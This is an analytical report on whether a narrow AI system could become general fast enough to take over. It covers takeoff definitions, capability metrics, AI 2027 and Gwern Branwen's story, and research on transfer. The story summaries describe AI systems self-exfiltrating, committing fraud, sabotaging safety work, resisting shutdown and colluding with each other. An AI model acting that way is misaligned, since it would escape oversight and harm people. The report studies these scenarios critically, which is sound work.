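# Could a narrow AI system gain general ability fast enough to take over? How to judge the scenarios and the objections

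## The question and the terms needed to judge it

Most artificial intelligence (AI) systems built since the 1950s did one thing, such as playing chess, sorting post or flagging fraudulent card payments. Since the 1960s, some researchers have argued that a machine good enough at designing machines could set off a rapid rise in machine ability, and that people might lose control of the result. In some current scenarios, this rise starts with an AI system that is good at only a few things. The system becomes good at nearly everything within days, months or a year, and it or its successor then takes control from humans.

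The history of chess programs is the simplest reason to doubt that a narrow AI system could become general. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Chess programs have become far stronger since then, but none has become anything more than a chess program. Why would anyone expect a narrow system to become general, do so quickly, and then be dangerous?

The usual reply is that chess is a bad example. Skill at chess does not help a program build a better chess program, whereas skill at programming and AI research does help an AI system build a better AI system. That difference is real, but an AI that speeds up AI research might still get better at little else, or improve only slowly, and even a very capable system might stay under human control. Anyone judging a scenario has to consider these possibilities separately, which is hard because writers on the subject use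 the same few words for different things.

### Narrow and general as matters of degree

A narrow AI system is competent at one task or a small family of tasks. A system with general capability is competent at most kinds of cognitive work, including work that its training did not cover. Few real systems are at either extreme, so it is useful to compare them by breadth (how many kinds of work they can do), level (how well they do that work compared with skilled people), and autonomy (how long they can continue without a person stepping in). Deep Blue had a very high level at chess but almost no breadth. A competent office temp has much more breadth, with unremarkable skill at any one task but the ability to learn most of them within a week.

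Today's leading AI models fit neither description. They converse, translate, write software and answer questions about law and medicine, so they are already broad. In 2026 they solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. They also fail at ordinary jobs. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave six models tasks from its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, asked models to design new tests of AI ability. Its own researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review.

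Much of this unevenness is a gap between verifiable tasks, on which models are strongest, and other tasks. A task is verifiable if a computer can check the result easily and automatically, as it can for a formal proof or a program that comes with tests. Developers can train a model on such tasks by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. This method is much harder to apply where success is vague or slow to appear, as when a scientist chooses a new research direction.

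So the realistic starting point for a takeover scenario is now a model with broad but uneven abilities that is very strong in a few areas, mostly mathematics and code, rather than something like Deep Blue. The question about chess then becomes a question about transfer, which occurs when training on some tasks improves performance on tasks outside the training set. If transfer is strong, gains in mathematics and code will come with gains in everything else, but if it is weak, a model could keep improving at mathematics and still be bad at most of the work an employee does.

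### Takeoff and takeover

A fast takeoff is a rise from roughly human-level to far superhuman capability in about a year or less. A takeover happens when AI systems gain control against human wishes and humans cannot reverse it. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026), from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, describes this outcome as superintelligent systems irreversibly escaping human control and acting to marginalise humanity.

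Takeoff refers to how fast an AI system's capability rises, and takeover refers to AI taking power from humans. Either a fast takeoff or a takeover could happen without the other. Capability might rise quickly inside a company whose staff keep the system contained and obedient. Or it might rise slowly over twenty years while people hand over one decision after another, until they can no longer take any of them back. Speed still affects the risk, because a fast rise leaves less time to notice and fix a problem, but neither evidence for a fast takeoff nor an argument for a slow one is enough to show whether humans will stay in charge.

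Popular accounts often use distinct terms interchangeably. *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) lists "intelligence explosion", "singularity" and "fast takeoff" as names for one event, the moment when machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence. This is harmless in an introduction for the public, but it causes trouble in an argument, because a reader who accepts one of these ideas may feel bound to accept the others.

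### Automation, acceleration and explosion

Recursive self-improvement means AI doing the research that produces more capable AI, which then does that research better. The term does not necessarily imply full automation or lasting acceleration. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, applies it even when humans still do almost all of the work, and also to cases in which the gains quickly fizzle out. Other writers reserve it for full automation. The economists Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, found the term used so inconsistently that they built their analysis around more exact ones. Their distinctions are worth adopting, and three claims in particular need separating.

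The automation claim is that AI can make technical improvements at least as good as those of human researchers, at the same cost. A company might still keep its human researchers because of regulation or because it is slow to change how it works.

The claim about acceleration is stronger. Self-sustaining acceleration is progress that keeps speeding up through its own feedback while outside inputs, such as human researchers and chips, stay fixed. Inputs must stay fixed in this definition because adding more of them can make progress very fast even when it isn't self-sustaining. AI companies have been adding staff and chips every year, and some of the recent rapid progress came from that.

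An intelligence explosion is a very rapid rise in AI capability driven by recursive self-improvement. Authors disagree about how rapid. The September 2026 warning paper discussed below uses the term for years of advances compressed into months or less, while Cunningham and colleagues use it for capability going to infinity in finite time. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity; researchers who use equations that reach infinity generally expect reality to depart from them before that point. In this report, "explosion" has the milder meaning unless otherwise stated.

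A made-up example shows how the three differ. Researchers often track algorithmic efficiency, which rises as less computation is needed to train a model to a given level of capability. (Cunningham and colleagues estimate a 700-fold gain since 2019, based on the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from that year.) Suppose AI systems take over all the research into algorithms. If the next doubling of efficiency takes six months, the one after it eight and the one after that eleven, then automation is complete but progress is slowing down, because good ideas are running out faster than the automated researchers are improving. Suppose instead that the next doubling takes six months and each later one takes 5 per cent less time than the one before. Progress then accelerates on its own, but the tenth doubling, which ends about four years in, still takes nearly four months, which is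 too slow to call an explosion. Growth models and measurements are needed to tell which case is closer to reality.

### Good's argument of 1965

The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

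Good's definition implies that the first machine could design better machines, but not that an explosion would follow. Ord points out that Good assumes, without saying so, that the process repeats, with the first machine building a second, the second building a third, and so on. Each round must also deliver enough improvement, soon enough, for the whole series to speed up. Cunningham and colleagues specify two reasons this may not happen. Ideas may become harder to find as research advances, or the loop may run into a bottleneck, an input whose scarcity limits progress however abundant the other inputs become. Diminishing returns of this kind are common, and in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required more and more research effort. These objections don't refute Good, but they mean that whether an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, as he claimed, depends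 on how large the improvements are and how quickly they arrive.

Good's argument also doesn't answer the question about chess, because it begins with a machine that already beats people at everything, and a narrow system is by definition nowhere near that. The model by Cunningham and colleagues can start with a narrow system. Its improvement loop needs only the abilities that are useful for finding better algorithms, and a system could have those while lacking most others. By the same reasoning, the loop could run at full speed and produce a system that is superb at optimising its own training but little changed at everything else.

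### Two yardsticks

Much of the evidence about speed comes in one of two units.

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled people's working time, that a model completes in half its attempts. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, the evaluators time skilled people on a set of tasks and have each model attempt every task around eight times. They then fit a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time, and the horizon is the point where the curve passes through 50 per cent. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, reported that the abilities relevant to AI research were still rising fast and becoming harder to measure. According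 to Newsroom America, their update added tasks that take people far longer than the original ones.

A horizon of 110 minutes means that the model has an even chance of completing tasks that take a person 110 minutes, when the tasks are drawn from one particular collection, mostly of software work. People often misread it as the time the model spends working, or as a sign that the model can do any job a person finishes in that time. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) calls the narrow range of tasks an important limitation, since AI ability varies greatly between types of task. An even chance is also a low bar for most jobs, so METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives horizons at 80 per cent reliability as well. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), by the writer Ramez Naam, compares horizons at that stricter level with data on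 real work inside two AI developers. Those horizons, estimated from models' benchmark scores, were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from 41 benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score for each model, and a model scores higher if it does well on the harder ones. Because the benchmarks overlap, the index can compare an old model with a new one even when the tests that challenged the old model have become too easy to be informative. The units are arbitrary. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, a score of 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, a score of 150. Only differences between scores are meaningful, much as with IQ scores. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in the autumn of 2026, 16 points above GPT-5. It would be meaningless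 to say that Astra is 28 per cent more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet because 166 is 28 per cent more than 130.

A single score also hides unevenness, which matters when judging whether narrow ability has become general. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra scored 166 overall, 170 for mathematics and 164 for software. Claude Fable 5.1 scored two points lower overall but 167 for software. A high score does not guarantee competence at ordinary work either. The two models at the top of the index were among the six that fell short of Epoch's employee standard in Hong's test. A rise on either measure is good evidence that models are improving at the kinds of tasks tested, but weaker evidence that they are improving at others.

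### Why the question is pressing now

On 28 September 2026, more than 20 researchers published a warning, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, along with OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They wrote in a personal capacity, according to *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026).

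In their mechanism, AI systems that get better and faster at AI research enlarge the effective research workforce, which then produces better systems, and the cycle repeats. They estimate that once systems reach expert level, if running costs are similar to today's, one leading company's computers could support the equivalent of millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies employ now. They also argue that AI research is likely to be among the first kinds of work to be automated, because it is mostly digital, it has many clear measures of success, and AI companies know their own workflows better than anyone else's.

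Some evidence for this comes from inside the companies. Anthropic reported that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. This figure measures automation. It does not by itself show acceleration, and Chan and colleagues do not claim that it does. They name four frictions: diminishing returns, limits on computing power and data, tasks that resist automation, and processes that take time, such as training runs of three months or more. They think the evidence on diminishing returns favours an explosion, though it rests on limited data and simplified models. They call the evidence on computing power mixed and say that direct evidence on slow processes is lacking. Overall, they judge that a coherent path to an explosion exists, and that the productivity gains from automation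 have not yet reached the level that would trigger one but are probably getting close.

The coverage was less careful. Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, reported the researchers as saying that models that automate their own improvement "will" create an explosion, where the paper has "could". Olson added further down that the researchers regard an explosion as far from certain, but the first version is the one that gets repeated, and it presents an explosion as following directly from automation.

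The prominence of Pachocki and Clark does little to settle the question, because although they see evidence that outsiders do not, they also work for companies that gain when people believe AI is about to become very powerful. The paper's closing line gives a better reason for urgency: "Once an intelligence explosion begins, the window for action may close." If that is right, proof would come too late to act on. This does not show that an intelligence explosion is likely, and anyone who wants governments to act on the warning still has to show that the chance is more than negligible. Outsiders can check only part of the case. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative.

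### The order of the tests

This report first breaks a takeover story into separate claims, to show which ones its conclusion depends on most. It then examines transfer, because the rest of the story matters little if training on narrow, checkable tasks gives only narrow ability. Next it considers whether ability could jump suddenly, and whether a system good mainly at AI research could build a general one. It then tests the improvement loop in theory, to find when the loop speeds up and when it dies away, and against measurements and physical limits. The separate question of whether a far more capable system could take control comes last, because it assumes that such a system exists.

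Those results let us distinguish arguments from dismissals and work out what a rigorous reply on either side has to show. Someone dismisses the scenario when they reject it without saying which of its premises is false. For example, "Chess programs never became anything else" is a dismissal unless the speaker says which premise it defeats, and the obvious candidate is the premise about transfer.

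## Writing a takeover story out as separate claims

Most people encounter takeover scenarios as stories, with the premises scattered among characters, dates and technical asides. To tell which premise an objection defeats, a reader first has to turn the story into a short list of claims, each of which could be false. Two well-known stories are useful for practice because one reaches its crisis in days and the other takes five years.

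### A search run that escapes

Gwern Branwen's *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022) is a short story about a researcher at a fictional company, MoogleBook. A reviewer wants error bars on a paper, so the researcher starts one more experiment and goes out while it runs. The experiment is an automated search for better machine-learning programs. It starts from basic operations such as matrix multiplication, combines them, and keeps the combinations that earn the most reward on a huge collection of tasks. The resulting system, HQU, trains on games, text prediction, web browsing and programming, and becomes an excellent programmer.

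Within a day HQU also becomes general. Branwen lists several possible causes, including a lucky constant, a repaired memory fault and a hardware error, without choosing between them. Small gains compound until HQU abruptly acquires the concept of being an agent in a world. Researchers in the story had expected this to require models at least a hundred times larger than the largest in existence.

The motive comes from HQU's reward and a piece of web text. The text describes Clippy, an AI that turns on people to make paperclips, and HQU assigns a probability of 0.001 per cent to being Clippy itself. It also calculates that Clippy could seize the computers that set its reward and raise the reward enormously. Even at that low probability, the expected reward is larger than anything HQU can get honestly. HQU starts to favour the actions Clippy would take, and then treats those actions as further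 evidence that it is Clippy.

HQU has internet access because its training tasks include live websites. It breaks into a badly written site with a standard attack, copies itself out, and exploits a flaw in a cryptocurrency. It spends the proceeds on cloud computing, faking video calls when a sales representative wants to see a face. Nobody stops it because the researcher is asleep, the run is too small to fall under the reporting rules, and the leap in ability looks like a minor bump in the logs.

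### AI 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published *AI 2027* in April 2025 with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander. In the scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain sets out to build AI that speeds up AI research. Its first important system, Agent-1, is good at many things and best at helping with research, but it fails at long tasks, even simple ones such as beating a video game it hasn't played before.

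Each agent helps to build the next. AI 2027 measures the effect with a multiplier, the number of weeks of ordinary algorithmic progress that OpenBrain makes in one week. With Agent-1, in early 2026, the multiplier is 1.5. In March 2027 Agent-3 automates coding, and 200,000 copies of it do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times human speed. The multiplier only reaches 4, because coding is no longer the main limit on progress. By September Agent-4 is better than any human at AI research, and the multiplier is about 50. In December, nine months after automating coding, OpenBrain has a system much better than the best human at every cognitive task.

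OpenBrain turns skill at coding into skill at everything partly by using its automated coders to build training exercises for whatever the agents do badly, such as choosing which experiments to run. It also trains each model on its own best work: the model thinks for a long time about a problem, the company keeps the best answers, and further training teaches the model to reach them quickly. AlphaGo mastered the board game Go this way, but a computer can score a game of Go. The scenario assumes that by 2027 models can judge vaguer kinds of work well enough for the method to succeed there. It covers the last step, from AI research to other fields, in one sentence: Agent-5 "can teach itself quickly to exceed top human experts".

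The agents develop the wrong goals because training mostly rewards success at tasks and can check honesty only in a few areas. Agent-4 ends up with the goals of continuing its research, gaining influence and avoiding shutdown. It designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4 rather than the company, and doesn't try to escape. Agent-5 gains power by being useful, first as an adviser to officials and later as the manager of weapons programmes and robot factories. The American and Chinese systems make a secret bargain, and in 2030 their joint successor kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

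People in this story notice the danger. Researchers catch Agent-4 apparently sabotaging safety work, and a whistleblower tells the *New York Times*. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to carry on, because the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese rival is two months behind. In an alternative ending, the committee slows down and a small group of humans keeps control.

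### The six-claim chain

The two plots have little in common, but both need the same six claims:

1. **Narrow skill:** an AI system becomes very good at a few things, usually including programming or AI research.
2. **Generality:** that skill leads to ability across most kinds of cognitive work, in the same system or a successor.
3. **Speed:** the change takes a year or less.
4. **Motive:** the general system pursues goals that conflict with human control.
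5. **Means:** it can gain enough power to make the loss of control irreversible.
6. **Failed response:** the people who could stop it don't notice, or don't act in time.

If one claim is false, the story cannot happen as told. Six claims that each look likely can also make an unlikely story when combined. A later section explains why estimating how unlikely takes some care.

It then helps to mark which claims the author supports with reasons that would still count without the plot, and which the author only narrates.

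| Claim | Branwen's story | AI 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow skill | Argued, from published work on automated search | Argued, from trends in coding ability and computing power |
| Generality | Narrated as a stroke of luck | Partly argued: the authors explain the training method but assume it works on vague tasks |
| Speed | Mostly narrated; a Go program did learn the game in under a day | Argued in a separate forecast, which relies partly on intuition |
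| Motive | Partly argued, from how reward might shape behaviour | Argued in general; the particular goals are a guess |
| Means | Narrated, using familiar kinds of hacking and fraud | Mostly narrated, with some argument about lobbying and robot factories |
| Failed response | Narrated, with much of it depending on bad luck | Mostly narrated, after about 25 role-playing exercises |

The summary of *AI 2027* points to supporting research for its claims about automated AI research, the goals of AI systems and the theft of models. It points to none for the claim that superintelligent systems will decide humanity's future, which covers most of the "means" step. Even the research on speed is weaker than it looks. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* concedes that there is too little evidence to extrapolate conclusively, so it relies on intuitive judgement. In Filan's interview *50 – Eli Lifland on AI 2027*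 (2026), Lifland said that the forecasts of timelines and takeoff came late, when changing the story's dates would have taken a lot of work, and that they mainly explained reasoning the team had already done. The forecasts therefore let readers check that reasoning, but they are not independent evidence for it.

Both stories begin with a system broader than a chess program. HQU trains on almost everything from the start, and Agent-1 already has expert knowledge of every academic field. Neither story was written to show that a truly narrow system could become general, so citing it for that claim goes beyond its purpose.

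### What detail does to a story

Someone might predict that an AI system will escape from a company's computers. Someone else might predict that it will escape at night through a badly written website and pay for its new servers with stolen cryptocurrency. The more detailed prediction cannot be more probable, because every case that fits it also fits the simpler one. Yet many people find the detailed one easier to believe because they can picture it happening. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

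Branwen's story also contains dozens of links to real research, and readers reacted to them differently in the LessWrong discussion of *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*. One found the number of links overwhelming and believed that each led to a clear example of feasibility. Another checked a link about MuZero, a game-playing program that Branwen had cited as a case of a network learning to search ahead internally. This reader objected that MuZero's designers had built the search in by hand. A third replied that the network trains to imitate the results of that search, so it may learn some of it. A reader who already knew many of the cited papers still couldn't work out how HQU was put together. This last complaint is the most serious, because sound papers on separate techniques do not show that the techniques would work together in one system.

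Lifland accepts the trade-off. He told Filan that vague statements are more likely to be true, and that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at its level of detail. From memory, he put the chance of the particular goals the team gave the agents at perhaps 10 or 20 per cent. He also pointed out that a story made only of likely steps can be unrealistically calm. If a dramatic event has a 3 per cent chance of happening each month, an author who always chooses the most likely outcome will never include it, although it is more likely than not to happen within two years.

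So a critic learns more by removing a detail and checking whether the claim it supports still stands than by showing that the detail is improbable. HQU could steal money some other way if the cryptocurrency flaw didn't exist, but without the sudden leap at three in the morning, it would remain a good programmer and there would be no story. AI 2027 identifies a detail that its own story depends on, which is that its agents stop reasoning in English and start reasoning in strings of numbers that people cannot read. AI 2027 says that if the agents kept thinking in mostly honest English, people would notice bad goals much more easily and the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic".

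A good story can still counter a sceptic's claim that there is no way for an AI system to get from a data centre to control of the world, by describing a way. If every step relies only on things that could happen as far as anyone knows, and the steps fit together, then no known fact rules the story out. Branwen had roughly this aim and wanted to use only known kinds of neural network and known effects of scale. But stories in which AI progress stalls, or in which everything goes well, can pass the same test.

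Writing a story can also show the writers which assumption they are relying on. The AI 2027 team tried to write a happy ending in which solving the safety problem took longer than two or three months, and Lifland says they had trouble making the international politics believable. In the ending they published, humanity has to be lucky about how long the problem takes. This doesn't prove that a longer pause is impossible, since other writers might make one believable, but it gives readers a reason to ask how long solving the problem would take and whether international politics would allow that much time.

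### What only the fast stories need

Slow takeover stories, in which people hand over control bit by bit, don't need the speed claim. Sometimes something goes wrong, such as a factory's AI system colluding with the auditors to report a profit that never existed. Someone fixes the fault and the handover continues. In the mildest versions, the AI systems never seize control, because people have already given it to them.

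Fast and slow stories therefore depend on different assumptions. A fast story like Branwen's assumes a lot about the machine, which has to improve too quickly for anyone to react and go from owning nothing to overpowering everyone. It assumes very little about people, since one careless decision to run or release the system is enough. The machines in a slow story can be much weaker, because they already run the factories by the time anyone resists. But the story needs a reason for thousands of people to keep using the technology after years of warnings, usually strong commercial or military pressure. It also needs repairs that work well enough to keep the systems in use without solving the problem. Sceptics can fairly doubt this, because governments did not go on using nuclear weapons as ordinary weapons of war after 1945, and a run of worsening AI disasters might make people similarly cautious.

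AI 2027 combines the two. Its takeoff is fast, but its takeover lasts more than two years and depends on officials who choose to trust the system. The story requires the speed claim and a lot of human error, but not a machine that can conquer the world from a rented server. Strong evidence against a fast takeoff would make Branwen's story untenable and seriously weaken AI 2027, but would barely affect the slow stories. Better protection against escape would weaken Branwen's story most, because Agent-4 in AI 2027 never tries to escape.

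### How AI 2027's predictions have fared

Unlike most such stories, AI 2027 makes dated predictions, and its authors have publicly graded them. The title misleads many readers. At publication, the authors thought 2027 was the most likely year for AI to reach general human level, but their median estimates, the dates by which they gave it an even chance, were somewhat later.

The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, published the first grades in February 2026 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Measurable progress had been about 65 per cent as fast as predicted. *AI 2027* had predicted a score of 85 per cent by the middle of 2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, and the best model reached 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's annual revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Most of the descriptive predictions held up, including the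 one that AI agents for everyday chores would struggle to find users.

The worst grade went to what may be the most important number, how much AI speeds up AI research. The newsletter Second Thoughts pointed out that this measure had moved at only 17 per cent of the predicted pace. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied there that they had since lowered their starting estimate, the speed-up in early 2025. The rate of increase since then was close to what they had expected. This is a reasonable defence of the predicted trend, but it also means that they overestimated the speed-up at the time they published.

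As of August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the overall pace at 70 to 90 per cent. It also recorded a clear miss. In the story, China merges its AI companies' research in mid-2026 and concentrates its computing power in one project, but the update reported no sign of this. The miss affects the "failed response" claim, because fear of China persuades the committee to carry on. The effect may be small, though, because the pressure to keep going could come from rivals at home. The February grading found American companies within about two months of each other, whereas the story had OpenBrain three to nine months ahead.

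It's unclear how much good grades should count, because so far they mostly concern coding skill, money and computing power, which belong to the start of the chain. One reader of Second Thoughts complained that AI 2027 is two stories, a steady climb until early 2027 and then an enormous leap, and that getting the climb right doesn't imply the leap. The reviewer similarly argued that people who expect an explosion and people who don't will predict much the same events until AI is close to matching humans at everything. Lifland thought this went too far, because he expects useful evidence before then, though perhaps nothing so obvious that it forces anyone to change their mind.

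The authors' forecasts have moved a long way in both directions. They moved later during 2025, and by early 2026 Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding was late 2029. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought it forward to mid-2028. The largest change came on 10 November, when *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that an AI system able to replace a company's entire human research staff would probably arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down. Three months earlier Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given even odds of that happening before 2029. The November update also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

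Their biggest reason was METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the increase. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a speed-up of 1.7 times from AI alone, which would put reality five months ahead of AI 2027. In August, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of such a speed-up by November. A result that surprising could mean takeoff is close, or that the estimate is too high. METR would not have been surprised if the true overall rate were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one, and outsiders cannot see most of the evidence it relied on. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the matter urgent. They warned that their modelling might contain errors, but doubted that any would change the main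 conclusion.

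## Testing whether training on narrow tasks gives general ability

In both takeover stories, an AI system that is excellent at programming leads to one that is good at almost everything. The programming system might build a broader successor, if its skill at AI research goes far enough. Or it could become broader itself through transfer, where skills learned on one task help with others. People who expect transfer usually point to language models, which learned to predict the next word and became good at many kinds of work. People who don't expect it point to game-playing programs, which stayed limited to games. Language models had a narrow training objective but learned from text on many subjects, whereas the game-playing programs trained only on games.

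### Narrow objectives, narrow data and narrow skills

A system's objective is what its training rewards, its data are the examples or situations it trains on, and its skill is what it can do afterwards. Any of these can be narrow while another is broad.

In AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, all three were narrow. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a neural network that takes in a board position and gives a probability for each move and an estimate of the result. The program is given only the rules and starts with random play. It then plays itself many times, searching through possible continuations to find better moves than the network would pick alone. Training adjusts the network to match the moves selected by the search and the results of the games. With almost the same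 settings for each game, AlphaZero overtook the champion chess program Stockfish after four hours and the champion program for shogi, or Japanese chess, after less than two. It then played Stockfish 100 times without losing.

DeepMind's method was general, but it produced a separate, narrow program for each game. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, points out that a network trained on chess cannot play Go well. To add a fourth game, people would have had to write in its rules and start training again from random play. Each run used 5,000 specialised chips just to generate the practice games.

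Predicting the next word is at least as narrow an objective as winning at chess. The model receives some text and assigns a probability to each possible next word, and training raises the probability of the word that came next. The breadth comes from the training data, which include much of the public internet. A model needs different skills to predict the last line of a proof, the next move in a chess commentary and the verdict in a court judgment, and the same objective rewards all of them.

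A language model may have broad skills even though its training objective is to predict the next word, so the objection that it "only predicts the next word" doesn't show that its abilities are narrow. AlphaZero used a general method to teach itself three games in a day, but that doesn't make it a general system or show that AI can teach itself anything.

Researchers who train a model "only on mathematics" almost always start with a language model already trained on a huge range of text. If the model then gets better at planning, narrow training has improved a broad model, which is much more plausible than a narrow system becoming broad.

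### When transfer should happen

Transfer should happen when tasks share structure, so that a procedure that works on one also works on another. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) reports an experiment in which small language models each trained on one of six social tasks and then attempted all six. Training on one price-negotiation task raised the score on another from 0.174 to 0.491. Training on a calendar task lowered the score on a job-interview task from 0.479 to 0.311.

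Varied data help because training strengthens any method that works, including tricks that work on only one task. A model that practises a single card game can do well by learning that game's best openings, but one that practises hundreds of games gains more from learning to reason from the rules. *Stratagem* (2026) treats reliance on one game's tricks as a basic barrier to transfer. The network also needs enough capacity to store a general procedure without overwriting other things it has learned. Capacity alone is not enough, because a large network with little data can memorise the answers.

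Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, turn part of this into mathematics. In their simplified account, a language model first chooses a strategy for a problem and then carries it out. Reinforcement learning makes the strategies that succeeded in training more likely, and this change carries over to a new problem if the model represents the new problem in a similar way. Let S be the strategies that the training favours for the new problem, V the strategies that would actually work on it, and P the probabilities in the original model. At the end of training, the chance of choosing a strategy that works is

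P(S and V) ÷ P(S)

Suppose a model given a puzzle checks cases one by one 20 per cent of the time, sets up equations 30 per cent of the time, and answers from memory the other 50 per cent. Mathematics training then makes it use only the first two methods, in the same ratio as before. If only checking cases solves the puzzle, its chance of choosing the right method doubles to 40 per cent (20 ÷ 50). If only answering from memory works, that chance falls from 50 per cent to zero.

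This account assumes a fixed list of strategies, so it cannot describe a model inventing a new one. It does explain how the same training can improve some abilities and damage others. It also implies that a large gain on the training task is a poor guide to how performance on other tasks will change.

### What mathematics training improves

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 downloadable models tuned for reasoning. Most of those that did well at mathematics failed to carry their gains into other fields. The models differed in many ways, so the team also ran a controlled experiment on Qwen3-14B-Base, a mid-sized model from Alibaba. They trained some copies to imitate a larger model's worked solutions to a set of mathematics problems, and another by reinforcement learning on the same problems, rewarding only correct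 final answers.

The score of the copy trained by reinforcement learning rose from 60 to 88 per cent on a standard mathematics test. Its scores also rose from 30 to 41 per cent on programming problems and from 43 to 58 per cent on graduate-level science questions, though it had trained on neither. A copy trained to imitate detailed solutions did about as well at mathematics, but its scores fell from 69 to 42 per cent at following instructions and from 36 to 2 per cent on a test involving made-up facts. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts, which probably changes its other behaviour less than imitation does. Huan and colleagues found smaller changes in the internal activity and word choice of the reinforcement-learning copy.

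The largest gain, on a test of planning, is harder to interpret. Huan and colleagues report a rise from 10.7 to 65.4 per cent, but Cheng and colleagues later tested the same original model on the same benchmark and measured 54.3 per cent before any mathematics training. The 10.7 per cent score may be so low because the model didn't present its answers in the expected form, even though it was able to do the test.

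The choice of starting score greatly affects the conclusion. Huan and colleagues summarise transfer with an index that divides the average relative gain outside mathematics by the average relative gain in mathematics, then multiplies by 100. Their model scored about 80 for other kinds of reasoning. Replacing their starting score for planning with Cheng and colleagues' lowers the index to about 14. Combining two teams' measurements is rough, but most of the index clearly comes from Huan and colleagues' surprisingly low starting score for planning.

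Cheng and colleagues also repeated the mathematics training and added a second model, Google's Gemma-3-12B. The table shows percentage scores before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics alone.

| Test | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 75.5 → 87.4 | 80.9 → 82.9 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.4 → 35.3 | 30.5 → 30.8 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
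| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| Using software tools (ToolUse) | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |

The two models' scores moved in opposite directions on planning, science and tool use. Gemma learned little mathematics, so it had less to transfer, and unlike the Qwen model it had already been trained as an assistant. Even so, testing only Qwen would have suggested that mathematics training improves planning, when Gemma's planning got worse.

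Some of the gains may also be improvements in reliability rather than new abilities. In a separate test, Cheng and colleagues gave each model 1,024 attempts at every problem. On MATH500, training raised Qwen's success rate on a single attempt from 73 to 87 per cent. But over all 1,024 attempts, the original model solved 97.8 per cent of the problems at least once and the trained model 96.6 per cent, so the original could already solve nearly everything the trained model could. On one planning puzzle outside the training data, however, training raised the share Qwen solved at least once from 34 to 51 per cent. Reliability also has great practical value. But if training mainly makes existing abilities reliable, the trained model's range of abilities depends on the range it started with.

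### Games and tasks without an answer key

Games look like a better way to teach general reasoning, because a computer can score them and developers can invent any number of them. In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) trained a copy of a small Qwen model on 100 games shown as grids of text symbols, and trained other copies on mathematics and on code by the same method. They then tested the original model and the trained copies on 3,100 reasoning puzzles from a separate collection. The original solved 56.0 per cent, the copy trained on code 59.0, the one trained on mathematics 62.3 and the one trained on games 63.5.

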